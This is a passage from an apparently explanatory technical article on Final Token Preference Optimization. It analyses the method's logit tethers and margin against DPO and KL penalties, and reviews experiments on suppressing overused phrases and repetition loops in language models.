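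The two losses also differ once training has succeeded. If a gap starts at −4 and reaches +2, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ still applies 71% of its initial push, while FTPO applies none.

Final Token Preference Optimization also differs from ordinary DPO by training on several chosen tokens at once, whereas DPO would raise only one per example. Liquid AI uses up to 20, explaining that a single replacement could become the next overused token. For instance, if every example taught the model to write "Nadia" instead of "Elara", the model could start overusing "Nadia".

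### The two tethers

Like DPO's loss, the preference term depends only on gaps, so FTPO needs its two penalties to hold the logits near their original values. For the target tokens $T$, meaning the chosen tokens and the rejected one, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\!\big(|y_j-y_j^{\text{ref}}|-\tau,\;0\big)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is how far a target logit can move in either direction without penalty, 0.5 by default. Beyond that, the penalty grows with the square of the excess, scaled by $\lambda_{\text{target}}$, which defaults to 0.05. Raising every target logit by 10 would leave the gaps between them unchanged but add about 4.5 to the loss.

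The second penalty covers $N$, the rest of the vocabulary, and has no window:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\big(y_j-y_j^{\text{ref}}\big)^2$$

Its default strength is 0.4. Both tethers compare logits rather than probabilities, so a large change in the target tokens does not create pressure on all the others.

Paech and colleagues say that the non-target tether strongly anchors the remaining vocabulary. It does anchor the vocabulary as a whole, but it constrains any single token much less, because the penalty is an average. With 100,000 non-target tokens, the loss rises by 0.4 if all of them move by 1 logit. If only one moves, but by 9 logits, as the bystander token did in the earlier three-token example, the loss rises by only about 0.0003, even though a single token with a very high logit can receive nearly all the probability.

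The average is useful because non-target logits rarely move alone. A large change in the hidden state shifts thousands of logits at once, and the tether penalises such changes heavily. This pushes training to widen the gap in other ways, such as changing the output vectors of the target tokens, which the non-target tether does not penalise.

FTPO computes both tethers only at the final position of each training example. They hold the other logits in place after a training prompt such as "Once upon a time, Princess", but no term in the loss measures how far the model has drifted in contexts outside the training set, such as "The committee concluded that". The tethers protect those contexts only if an update that is harmless in the training examples is also harmless elsewhere, which is plausible for similar stories but less certain for other kinds of text.

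The default strength of 0.4 is also not safe for every model. The developer Quazim0t0, in *Anti-DEGR ToolKit*, reports using FTPO against repetition loops in a model with only 86 million parameters, with several strengths for the tether on the other logits:

| Tether strength | Generations that looped | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 64% | n/a |
| 3.0 | 52% | −0.1% |
| 1.0 | 24% | +5.8% |
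| 0.4 | 10% | +15.4% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a rise means the model got worse. At 0.4, the model also stopped reusing relevant material from earlier in the text. These results come from one developer's tests on a tiny model, with each loop rate measured over 90 generations, but they show a clear trade-off. With a weaker tether, training removed more loops but did more damage elsewhere.

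### A worked example

In this invented example, the reference model's logits after "Princess" are 12 for "Elara", 8 for "Nadia" and 7.5 for "Freya". No other token has a noticeable probability, and the non-target logits do not change.

The gaps are −4 for "Nadia" and −4.5 for "Freya". Both are negative, so both names have a weight of 1. With a margin of 2, the preference loss is the plain average of softplus(6) and softplus(6.5), or about 6.25. The tether term is still zero because no logit has moved.

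Now suppose training lowers "Elara" to 8 and raises the other two names to 10. Both gaps are exactly 2 and the preference loss switches off. "Elara" has moved by 4, "Nadia" by 2 and "Freya" by 2.5. Subtracting the free half-logit leaves 3.5, 1.5 and 2, so the tether costs

$$0.05\times\frac{3.5^2+1.5^2+2^2}{3}\approx 0.31$$

Training has removed a loss of 6.25 and added a penalty of 0.31, the smallest penalty that meets the margin for both names.

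With a margin of 16, the same starting logits give a preference loss of about 20. Training could meet this margin by lowering the logit for "Elara" to −1 and raising the logits for the other two names to 15.

| Margin | Stage | Elara | Nadia | Freya | Preference loss | Target tether cost | Probability of Elara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Start | 12 | 8 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 0 | 97% |
| 2 | Margin met | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.31 | 6.3% |
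| 16 | Start | 12 | 8 | 7.5 | 20.25 | 0 | 97% |
| 16 | Margin met | −1 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 4.1 | about 1 in 18 million |

The tether penalty is now about 13 times as high, but it is still small next to the reduction of 20 in loss from training, so the tether alone does not stop the larger move. Just before the gaps reach 16, the preference term pushes the logit for "Elara" down with a strength of 0.5, while the tether pulls it up with a strength of about 0.42. The tether is an average over all the target tokens, so its pull on each would be weaker still in real examples, which have at least four chosen tokens.

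The extra movement makes almost no difference to a reader, since "Elara" was already down to 6.3% with a margin of 2. In a real model, lowering one logit by 13 would probably also move the logits of other tokens, a risk the table doesn't show.

Raising the margin to 16 delays the switch-off and also moves the softplus curve, so the push stays near full strength until the gap is well into double figures. With a margin of 2 and no switch-off, the push would still fade soon after the gap passed the margin, and at a gap of 7 it would be below 1% of its maximum. When Paech and colleagues raised the margin to 16 and ended up with a model that repeated one word, they had therefore changed both the switch-off and the size of gap that the loss rewards.

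The documentation for the FTPO software lists a scale of 0.1 on the preference loss that is absent from the published formula. If that number multiplies the whole term, the starting loss with a margin of 16 is about 2 instead of 20, and a tether penalty of 4.1 would outweigh any reduction in the preference loss. In this example, the tether would then stop the chosen names when they led by roughly 1 to 1.5 logits. The damage in the margin-16 experiment suggests that the tether limited the update less effectively in practice, although a real model's logits move together and could overshoot the point where the preference loss and the tether balance.

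### The taper weight

According to Paech and colleagues, the preference penalty tapers smoothly to zero as a chosen token approaches the margin. The formula they print does not always do this, because it divides by the sum of the weights. If every chosen token has the same gap $\Delta$, they all have the same weight $w$, and it cancels:

$$\frac{\sum_{c} w\,\text{softplus}(m-\Delta)}{\sum_{c} w}=\text{softplus}(m-\Delta)$$

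The loss is then an ordinary softplus all the way to the margin. With a margin of 2 and equal gaps, it compares as follows with a version that multiplies by the weights and takes a plain average:

| Gap | Taper weight | Loss as printed | Loss with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.66 |
| 1.9 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | undefined (0/0) | 0 |

At the margin, the printed formula divides zero by zero, so an implementation needs a rule for this case. The simplest is to add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the loss zero there. Margin clipping still ends the push at the margin, but the loss drops from about 0.69 to zero almost at once.

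The weights affect the update when the gaps differ. Suppose "Nadia" is level with "Elara" and "Freya" leads "Elara" by 1.5, giving them weights of 1 and 0.25 respectively. If the software treats the weights as fixed when it computes gradients, about 85% of the upward push goes to "Nadia", compared with about 59% if both had equal weight. This seems sensible, since "Freya" is already much closer to the margin.

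The loss in this example is about 1.90. When "Freya" reaches a lead of 2, its small term drops out of the average, leaving only the larger term for "Nadia", and the loss rises to 2.13. If the gradients also pass through the weights, gradient descent would then pull "Freya" back towards "Elara", the opposite of what the training is for. Software can prevent this by holding the weights constant, a routine step that the formula doesn't specify.

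The missing taper probably matters little at a margin of 2, because it affects only the last two logits of a much longer move, but it matters more at a margin of 16. In the worked example, a taper with a plain average and fixed weights would let the tether stop the chosen names at a lead of about 11, whereas the formula as printed keeps pushing until they lead by 16.

### Frozen layers and early stopping

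The remaining restraints are separate from the loss and limit which weights can change. In their main experiments, Paech and colleagues froze every layer of gemma-3-12b except the last five and the output head, the matrix that holds the tokens' output vectors. This leaves the early layers, which do the first processing of every text, unchanged. Even in the last five layers, the published configuration trains only two kinds of matrix. The adapter's rank of 256 still allows plenty of freedom in how the trained weights change.

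Paech and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B needed a tighter limit, because it became repetitive in long stories unless they trained only the output head. This is consistent with a proof by Razin and colleagues that training on a single-token pair cannot make the chosen token less likely if the hidden state stays fixed. The proof covers one pair at a time, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for FTPO, which uses several chosen tokens. But training only the output head does prevent the hidden-state changes that let other tokens overtake the chosen ones.

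Training is also limited to one pass through at most 12,000 examples, or 800 updates of 15 examples each. It stops earlier if preference accuracy reaches 0.85. According to a comment in the configuration, training past that point may overtrain the model.

This early stop may often take effect before margin clipping does. Preference accuracy counts a chosen token as winning even if it leads by only 0.01 logits, whereas clipping starts at a lead of 2. When training stops at an accuracy of 0.85, many of the winning tokens could still be short of that margin. In such a run, clipping mainly stops updates from the easiest examples, whose logits might otherwise keep drifting while the model learns the rest.

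Liquid AI stops training much earlier, typically at a preference accuracy of 0.35 for doom loops, when the rejected token is still more likely than the chosen one in most examples. This usually cut the share of looping answers from 20–30% to 1–2%. Training for longer tended to degrade the models and often introduced new loops, even though the loss included both tethers. Liquid AI also trains far more of the model, with adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices as well as the output head, which may be why its models overtrain so easily.

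## Why tether logits with squared error instead of a KL penalty?

Preference training commonly uses a KL penalty, which compares the model's probabilities with the reference model's, to keep the two close. FTPO instead applies squared error to the difference between their logits. Paech and colleagues chose logits because suppression moves a lot of probability from one token to the rest of the vocabulary, and they expected a KL penalty to affect tokens that training had no reason to change. The algebra mostly supports this expectation, but it also shows that squared error misses some damage that a KL penalty would catch.

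### How a KL penalty pushes on bystanders

Write $p_j$ for a token's probability under the model in training and $p_j^{\text{ref}}$ for its probability under the reference model. Since $\log p_i=y_i-\log\sum_k e^{y_k}$, the divergence from the reference to the trained model is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{ref}}\|\,p)=\text{constant}-\sum_i p_i^{\text{ref}}\,y_i+\log\sum_k e^{y_k}$$

The constant depends only on the reference model. Differentiating the other two terms gives

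$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}}{\partial y_j}=p_j-p_j^{\text{ref}}$$

Gradient descent on this penalty lowers the logit of any token that has become more likely than it was in the reference model, whatever the reason.

Suppose an example has four chosen tokens, and the rejected token starts at 90% probability and a bystander at 1%. Training lowers the rejected token's logit by about 4.4 and changes no other logit. The table gives the derivative of each penalty. The KL penalty has a weight of 1, and the squared error uses FTPO's default strengths. A negative derivative means the penalty pulls the logit up.

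| Token | Reference probability | New probability | KL derivative | Squared-error derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90% | 10% | −0.80 | −0.08 |
| Bystander | 1% | 9% | +0.08 | 0 |
| All others together | 9% | 81% | +0.72 | 0 |

The bystander's probability has risen ninefold even though its logit has not moved. A KL penalty pushes that logit down, while squared error leaves it unchanged. The last row includes the chosen tokens, so a KL penalty would also work against the tokens training is meant to favour.

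This pressure could do damage in other contexts, because the model can lower the bystander's logit only by changing weights that it also uses there, and the bystander's probability in those contexts may already have been right. Liquid AI gives the same reason for keeping the penalty in logit space when it uses FTPO against doom loops.

### Where the freed probability goes

The KL penalty's gradient on non-target logits depends on how training widens the gap between the chosen and rejected logits. Suppose the rejected token again starts at 90%, the chosen tokens share 5% and the non-target tokens share the other 5%. If training lowers the rejected logit by 2.2 and raises each chosen logit by 2.8, the rejected token ends at 10%, the chosen tokens share 85% and the non-target tokens still share 5%. The KL derivative is then zero for every non-target logit. A KL penalty would therefore favour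 updates that give all the freed probability to the chosen tokens.

Under a KL penalty, names not listed in a training example would gain no probability when "Elara" became rare. That might be bad for writing, since a princess can have many names besides the listed ones. Under FTPO's tether, the probabilities of unlisted names can rise while their logits stay the same.

The logit changes that Paech and colleagues measured suggest that this happens. In their default run, the rejected logits fell by 3.93 on average, the chosen logits rose by 1.23 and the others fell by 0.26. Changes of that size would raise the non-target tokens in this example from 5% to about 17%, and a KL penalty would push them back down. So the effect that worried Paech and colleagues would occur at realistic settings. These figures don't show whether it would harm the model, since training with a KL penalty might have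 settled on different changes. Their paper reports no run with KL in place of squared error. Its comparison with DPO doesn't answer the question either, because DPO has no separate KL penalty and also lacks FTPO's margin.

### Reversing the divergence

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback usually runs the other way, from the trained model to the reference. Its derivative is

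$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^{\text{ref}})}{\partial y_j}=p_j\left(\log\frac{p_j}{p_j^{\text{ref}}}-D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^{\text{ref}})\right)$$

In the example with the 1% bystander, this version pushes the bystander down with a strength of 0.04, half as hard as before. But it also pushes on tokens whose probability has not changed. For those tokens the logarithm is zero, leaving $-p_j D_{\text{KL}}$, so gradient descent raises their logits whenever the two distributions differ on other tokens.

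*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) identifies a similar upward push when a small model learns to imitate a large one using reverse KL. The push on the token the small model is supposed to predict continues even after the two models agree on it, which makes the small model overconfident. The paper also finds that reverse KL gives weak guidance on the other tokens.

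The factor $p_j$ causes a further problem for suppression. Once the rejected token has become very unlikely, the penalty almost stops pulling it back:

| Fall in the rejected logit | Pull from KL, reference to trained | Pull from KL, trained to reference | Pull from FTPO's tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 0.90 | 0.0003 | 0.25 |

Squared error pulls a logit back harder the further it moves from its reference value, which is useful when the danger is a logit that never stops falling. The pull from a KL penalty, measured from the reference to the trained model, levels off at the rejected token's original probability, here 0.9. The weight a developer gives each penalty scales its pull but doesn't change how that pull varies with distance.

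### Harmless shifts and runaway tokens

The two penalties also differ in which changes they penalize heavily. The next table compares KL from the reference to the trained model, again weighted by 1, with the total of FTPO's two tethers. It uses gemma-3-12b's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens.

| Change | KL penalty | FTPO's tethers |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected logit falls by 4.4 and no other logit moves | 1.76 | 0.15 |
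| Every logit rises by 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Half the non-target logits rise by 1 and half fall by 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| One very unlikely token rises by 17 | 1.23 | 0.0004 |

The third row assumes that the target tokens hold 90% of the probability and that the two halves of the remaining vocabulary start with equal shares.

Raising every logit by 1 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but FTPO's penalty for it is 0.41, higher than for the intended suppression in the first row. This rules out some updates that are harmless at that position. The restriction may matter little in practice, since the model starts with no uniform shift and training doesn't particularly require one. A developer could also remove the penalty on uniform shifts by subtracting the average change from each logit's change before squaring.

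The runaway token in the last row is a more serious problem. A rise of 17 logits takes its probability from one in ten million to about 71%. Because the non-target tether is an average, the penalty for this rise is only $0.4\times 17^2/262{,}000\approx 0.0004$. The token would have to rise by about 512 logits to incur the same penalty as every non-target token moving by 1. KL pushes the runaway token down with a strength of 0.71, compared with about 0.00005 for the tether.

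The tether can still stop such a token indirectly, because other logits usually move with it. If the root-mean-square change in those other logits is 1.7, the penalty is about 1.16, and nearly all of it comes from them. The tether does almost nothing to stop a token that rises mostly alone. This matters because a single token can take over a model's output, as *ECHO* (2026) documents with what it calls vocabulary wells.

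### Logit matching in image classifiers

Matching logits by squared error is much older than FTPO. Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana used it in 2013 for knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised a KL loss for distillation, with a temperature $\tau$ that divides the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so unlikely classes count for more.

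Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, worked out how the two losses are related. For $K$ classes, with student logits $z^s$ and teacher logits $z^t$, the derivative of the KL loss at very high temperature approaches

$$\frac{1}{K}(z_k^s-z_k^t)-\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_j(z_j^s-z_j^t)$$

The first term is the derivative of a squared error. The second subtracts the average logit difference, so KL at high temperature amounts to a squared error that does not penalise shifting every logit by the same amount. Kim and colleagues thought the second term hindered matching the teacher, and dropped it.

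In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, squared error gave the best or joint best accuracy for all five students. One student reached 75.54% with squared error, 72.90% with KL at a temperature of 1, and 75.51% with KL at infinite temperature. On ImageNet, which is much larger, squared error gave 75.84%, below both KL at a temperature of 20 (77.52%) and training with no teacher (76.28%).

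Squared error also did worst when the teacher was poorly trained, at 49.20% against 52.07% for the best KL setting. Kim and colleagues explain that matching logits closely copies a weak teacher's mistakes as well as its knowledge. In suppression training, the reference model is a teacher with a known mistake, because it prefers the rejected token. FTPO deals with this by tethering the target tokens more loosely than the rest.

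Squared error has also helped against forgetting. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on a series of tasks. Their method, Dark Experience Replay, stores a sample of past images with the logits the model gave them at the time. While the model learns a new task, a squared-error penalty keeps its logits on those images close to the stored values. Buzzega and colleagues preferred this to KL because the softmax discards information; FTPO uses squared error for a different reason. Their method did much better than methods that penalise changes in the weights.

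Dark Experience Replay applies its penalty to old examples while the model learns from new ones. FTPO applies its tethers only at the positions it is trying to change, so Dark Experience Replay's success is weak evidence that they protect the rest of a model's behaviour.

### Comparisons in language models

For language models, the results of squared error depend heavily on how it weights the tokens. In *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025), Kim, Shin and colleagues distilled a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 0.1 billion. They scored the student by how much its answers overlapped with reference answers, averaged over five benchmarks:

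| Loss | Average score |
|---|---|
| KL | 16.68 |
| Squared error, all tokens weighted equally | 8.63 |
| The same, without penalising uniform shifts | 13.37 |
| Squared error, weighted by the student's probabilities | 20.39 |
| The same, without penalising uniform shifts | 20.65 |

The comparison between KL and squared error is somewhat uneven, because Kim and colleagues tuned the settings for KL but used one fixed configuration for the squared-error variants. The differences among the squared-error variants are still informative. Allowing uniform logit shifts helped a lot when all tokens had equal weight, but very little when tokens were weighted by the student's probabilities.

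FTPO's non-target tether weights all tokens equally, like the version that scored 8.63, but that score is a poor indication of how well the tether works. A small student starts far from its teacher and may be unable to reproduce all of the teacher's logits, whereas a model in FTPO training starts as an exact copy of its reference.

Weighting by the trained model's current probabilities could fix the problem with runaway tokens. The token that rose by 17 logits to a probability of 71% would incur a penalty of about 82 instead of 0.0004, and a bystander whose logit had not moved would still incur none. But this weighting would hardly resist the token's rise until it was already fairly likely. It also did badly when Kim and colleagues distilled a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model into a 2-billion-parameter one with about 1,000 examples per task. The student trained with squared error weighted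 by its own probabilities scored zero on school arithmetic, compared with 24.03% for the one trained with KL. Paech and colleagues report no test of such a weighting for suppression.

*Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) offers a closer analogue to a tether, because its student and teacher are nearly the same model. It used a KL loss to train quantised copies of models, which store their numbers at 4-bit precision, to match the originals. One 49-billion-parameter model ended with a divergence of 0.004 from the original, compared with 0.311 after ordinary next-token training. KL can therefore hold a model very near its reference. This does not refute the argument for FTPO, because quantisation involves no token to suppress, and the pressure on bystanders arises only when training deliberately moves a large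 amount of probability.

Their results also offer some evidence that a penalty at some positions can protect a model elsewhere. Quantising a 7-billion-parameter model reduced its accuracy on a mathematics competition from 63.5% to 58.7%. Training the quantised model to match the original on code alone raised accuracy to 62.0%, as did training it on both mathematics and code. This is encouraging for FTPO, but the full training run used about 0.8 billion tokens, while FTPO's tethers act at no more than 12,000 positions and compete with a preference loss.

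A developer could instead apply a penalty to ordinary text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) does this with text the model generates without a prompt. In a test with a 2-million-parameter model that learned four simple digit tasks in turn, adding such text eliminated forgetting. In a more realistic test, a KL penalty on the replayed text resulted in the least forgetting, slightly less than with ordinary next-token training on the same text. That test did not include squared error on logits.

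The objection to KL is much weaker for such text, since most of its positions have no token that needs to lose probability. The exceptions are the positions where the model writes phrases it overuses. A KL penalty on unfiltered text from the original gemma-3-12b would also help preserve "Elara", so a developer would have to exclude those positions.

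## What did suppression training achieve, and at what cost?

In the main experiments of Paech and colleagues, FTPO removed between 83% and 92% of the banned patterns from gemma-3-12b's stories, and an AI judge scored the writing about as highly as before. DPO removed about 81% and made the writing clearly worse. The DPO runs, however, used a setting that lets a model drift far. At a safer setting, DPO did very little harm but also suppressed less.

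### The Antislop experiments

Paech and colleagues tested gemma-3-12b, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B with ban lists of 1,000 to 8,000 patterns. For each method and list size, the model wrote 1,000 stories from Reddit prompts that were not in the training data. The suppression rate is the percentage fall in banned patterns compared with the original model.

OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the stories on six qualities, including grammar, coherence and repetition, to give a writing score out of 100. In a harder test, the models wrote stories of about 30,000 tokens over several turns, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 graded those. Paech and colleagues consider the long stories especially useful for exposing repetition from overtraining. They also computed lexical diversity, an average of several measures of vocabulary variety, scaled so that the untrained model scores 100. They checked for damage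 outside fiction with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

DPO used the same preference pairs as FTPO, with $\beta=0.1$, and the same frozen layers and early stop at a preference accuracy of 0.85. The results for gemma-3-12b were:

| Training | Writing | Long stories | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
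| None | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% | 0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9% | 87.6% | 92.4% |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 56.5% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% | 82.0% |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 54.9% | 86.1% | 80.6% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% | 81.4% |

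DPO did worse than FTPO on every measure at every list size. The difference was largest in the long stories, where DPO with 8,000 patterns cut the model's score by nearly half. The model's vocabulary also narrowed by about a quarter.

FTPO suppressed banned patterns much better than DPO when the list had 2,000 patterns, but only slightly better when it had 8,000. For every 100 banned patterns the untrained model would have written, about 8 remained after FTPO and 18 after DPO with the shorter list, compared with 17 and 19 with the longer one. At 8,000 patterns, nearly all of FTPO's advantage was therefore in text quality. Its lead in suppression may have shrunk because the training data did not grow with the list. The published configuration for 2,000 patterns allows at most 12,000 examples, an average of six per pattern. If the same limit applied to the 8,000-pattern list, the average was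 at most 1.5.

The table also shows that, with 2,000 patterns, FTPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and the score for long stories by 3.8. The abstract's claim that FTPO maintains or improves performance fits the 8,000-pattern run much better than this one.

On MMLU, DPO scored about 2 points below FTPO at each list size, but both methods lost the most with 2,000 patterns and the least with 8,000. Most of the drop with the shortest list may therefore have come from something the two methods shared, such as the training examples, rather than from the loss function. Chance could also explain it, because the table has only one trained model for each setting.

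All the writing scores come from AI judges, and Paech and colleagues call for a replication with human raters. The GPT-5 rubric mostly targets faults that overtraining causes, so it is better suited to detecting damage than to judging whether a story is good. Still, a quirk of the judge is unlikely to explain the gap between the methods, because lexical diversity, which is measured without a judge, fell in the same runs as the writing scores. Paech and colleagues also found a similar pattern with 96 prompts from a separate creative-writing benchmark, although the smaller sample made those results less precise.

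### Results on two larger models

Mistral-Small gave the cleanest result. FTPO suppressed 89.5% of the 1,000 listed patterns, and the writing score rose from 72.9 to 74.6. The score for long stories rose from 56.0 to 58.4, while MMLU and GSM8K scores each fell by half a point or less.

Llama-3.3-70B was harder to train, and FTPO suppressed only 66.4% of a 1,000-pattern list. The model lost just 0.2 points on MMLU and 0.6 on GSM8K, and its writing score fell from 64.3 to 63.2. Paech and colleagues attribute the weaker suppression to training only the output head, which they did because the model otherwise became repetitive.

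That explanation makes sense given how logits are computed. If the hidden states cannot change, training can lower the logit of "cat" before "catatonic" only by changing the output vector for "cat", which is also used to compute its logit in every other context. The model can therefore suppress "cat" selectively only where its hidden states already distinguish contexts where the token is unwanted from those where it is acceptable. Training more layers of Llama might have suppressed unwanted tokens further, but also caused the repetition that Paech and colleagues were trying to avoid.

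They report no DPO results for either of these models, so their evidence that FTPO beats DPO comes only from gemma-3-12b, although they have evidence from three model families that FTPO works.

### DPO at gentler settings

Stopping at a preference accuracy of 0.85 suits FTPO better than DPO. In another experiment, Paech and colleagues used each method to train gemma-3-12b on a 1,000-pattern list to a series of increasing accuracy targets. They adjusted the learning rates so that both methods reached each target after about the same number of examples. FTPO preserved writing quality up to nearly 100% accuracy. With DPO, quality fell sharply beyond 40%, and the logits kept moving away from the reference as training went on.

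The main table therefore compares FTPO within its safe range with DPO at about twice its highest safe accuracy. An obvious alternative is to stop DPO at 40% accuracy. Most chosen tokens would then still be less likely than the rejected one, but that wouldn't necessarily mean suppression had failed. Preference accuracy is a poor guide to how often the model will write the banned phrase, because it ignores how much less likely the chosen tokens are.

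Suppose four chosen tokens each start 4 logits behind the rejected token, and no other token has a noticeable probability. The rejected token's probability is then

$$\frac{1}{1+4e^{-4}}\approx 93\%$$

If training narrows each gap to half a logit, the probability falls to

$$\frac{1}{1+4e^{-0.5}}\approx 29\%$$

The rejected token is still more likely than every chosen token, so preference accuracy on this example is zero before and after training. Yet the model is now less than a third as likely to begin the banned phrase. DPO stopped at 40% might suppress a useful share of the list with little damage, but Paech and colleagues give no suppression rate for such a model.

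They did test a different way of making DPO gentler, again with a 1,000-pattern list, by training gemma-3-12b with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. Lower values, which let the push on each pair persist for longer, markedly reduced text quality. With $\beta=1.0$, DPO suppressed 74.7% of the banned patterns and lost less than 1% of quality. FTPO suppressed 94.4%, also with a loss of less than 1%.

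With a large enough $\beta$, DPO removed three-quarters of the banned patterns with hardly any measured drop in quality, even though its loss function has no margin clip and no separate penalty on logits. Much of the damage in the main table must therefore have come from the choice of $\beta=0.1$, and the lack of a tether can't explain all of it. FTPO still suppressed more, leaving about 6 of every 100 banned patterns compared with DPO's 25 or so.

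The difference may come from where each loss stops pushing. With $\beta=1$, DPO's push has almost gone once the chosen token has gained 5 logits on the banned one. A chosen token that started 4 logits behind is then 1 ahead, but one that started 8 behind is still 3 behind, which leaves the banned token about 20 times as likely. If so, the phrases a model is most likely to produce would be the hardest for DPO to suppress. FTPO keeps pushing until the chosen token leads by 2 logits, wherever it started.

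The sweep over $\beta$ cannot confirm this explanation. FTPO also trains several chosen tokens per example, where DPO trains one, and it has the tethers. Any of these differences could have contributed to the better result. Paech and colleagues think the main reason is that FTPO keeps logits near the reference while letting the target tokens' logits move, but comparing two whole methods cannot isolate that effect.

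### What replaces the banned phrases

A suppression rate covers only the patterns on the list, so it would stay high if a model stopped using "Elara" and named every heroine "Lyra" instead.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports displacement of this kind when prompts included lists of forbidden names. The study collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and measured repetition as the probability that two characters drawn at random from a set of stories would share a name. The listed names recurred less, but new names became common in their place. The models also invented more names, and the share of characters with names found in civil registries fell by more than half.

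Mozo Quesada and colleagues did no training, so their result does not carry over directly to FTPO. FTPO uses many chosen tokens, which should help prevent one overused word from replacing another. The diversity scores in the main table are weaker evidence of this than they appear, because one of the measures behind them, the share of distinct words within a moving window of 500 tokens, would not change if "Lyra" replaced "Elara" in every story.

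Paech and colleagues provide better evidence by ranking the words and phrases that their trained version of gemma-3-12b, other models and several human authors each overuse. The trained model's ranking was closer to the human authors' than that of any other model they tested. This suggests that training did more than replace one set of machine clichés with another, but a direct count of newly common names would be clearer evidence.

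Their software can also run further rounds of analysis and ban any phrases that have become overused since the first list was made. The published configuration for gemma-3-12b adds no patterns in later rounds, so the reported suppression rates are for a fixed list.

### Blocking phrases during generation

A developer who controls the text-generation software can suppress phrases without training. The crudest way is token banning, which subtracts 100 from the logit of the first token of each banned pattern at every step, so it also suppresses other words that start with that token. Banning 8,000 patterns reduced gemma-3-12b's writing score from 67.8 to 28. Paech and colleagues consider the method unusable even with 2,000 patterns.

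The Antislop Sampler, which backtracks only after a complete banned pattern appears, did much better. At full strength it suppressed every banned pattern, and the writing scored slightly higher than the untrained model's. It beat FTPO on both measures, and it carries no risk of collapse from training because it doesn't change the weights.

Blocking patterns during generation is slow. Throughput falls by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same amount of text takes about three times as much computing time in the first case and 25 times as much in the second. Some of this slowdown comes from the implementation that Paech and colleagues timed, which generates text in chunks and checks for banned patterns only after each chunk is complete. A version built into the generation engine could discard less text. Even so, FTPO has a clear advantage for anyone serving a model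 to many users, because its extra computing is done only once, during training.

The sampler can also handle sentence patterns that have no fixed wording. Patterns like "It's not X, it's Y" were up to 6.3 times as common in some models' output as in human writing. Paech and colleagues described the pattern with regular expressions (rules for matching text), and the sampler removed every match from the output of qwen3-4b, a small model.

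Training such a pattern away is harder. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) describes an attempt with DPO at $\beta=0.1$, using training pairs that matched emphatic "Not X. Y" passages with plainer paraphrases. The result did not generalise, and the project instead released an adapter trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on plain responses. This DPO was applied to whole passages, so it is only loosely comparable with the single-token version in the Antislop experiments. It also failed in a different way, by not changing the model's habit broadly enough.

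### Using a banned phrase on request

An ideal method would suppress a phrase in ordinary stories but still allow it when a user needs it. Paech and colleagues tested this by asking for a 500-word story that used a particular banned phrase exactly three times.

The sampler worked best at a ban strength of 0.4, which divides the probability of the phrase's first token by 10,000. It removed 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories and fully allowed them on request. The phrase can still appear after such a large reduction because an explicit instruction makes the alternatives even less likely. At a strength of 1, the sampler blocks the phrase even when the user asks for it. Paech and colleagues report that FTPO can also suppress over 90% of banned patterns in normal writing and allow them when the context requires them.

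The test is fairly easy because the prompt contains the exact phrase and the model can copy it. Often a banned word is the natural choice even though nobody has asked for it, such as "tapestry" in an essay on wall hangings. FTPO's training data should protect some of these uses, since the pipeline drops examples with too few good alternatives. Testing such cases would be a better measure of whether the model has lost useful vocabulary.

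### Training against repetitive loops

The strongest practical results for FTPO come from a different problem, the "doom loops" in which reasoning models keep repeating a passage. In July 2026 Liquid AI released Antidoom, its version of the pipeline for preventing these loops. Liquid AI attributes them to three causes acting together. First, training has made some tokens, such as "Wait", too likely when the model is uncertain how to continue. Second, each repetition of a passage makes the next one more likely. Third, developers usually run reasoning models at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, so chance rarely breaks the cycle.

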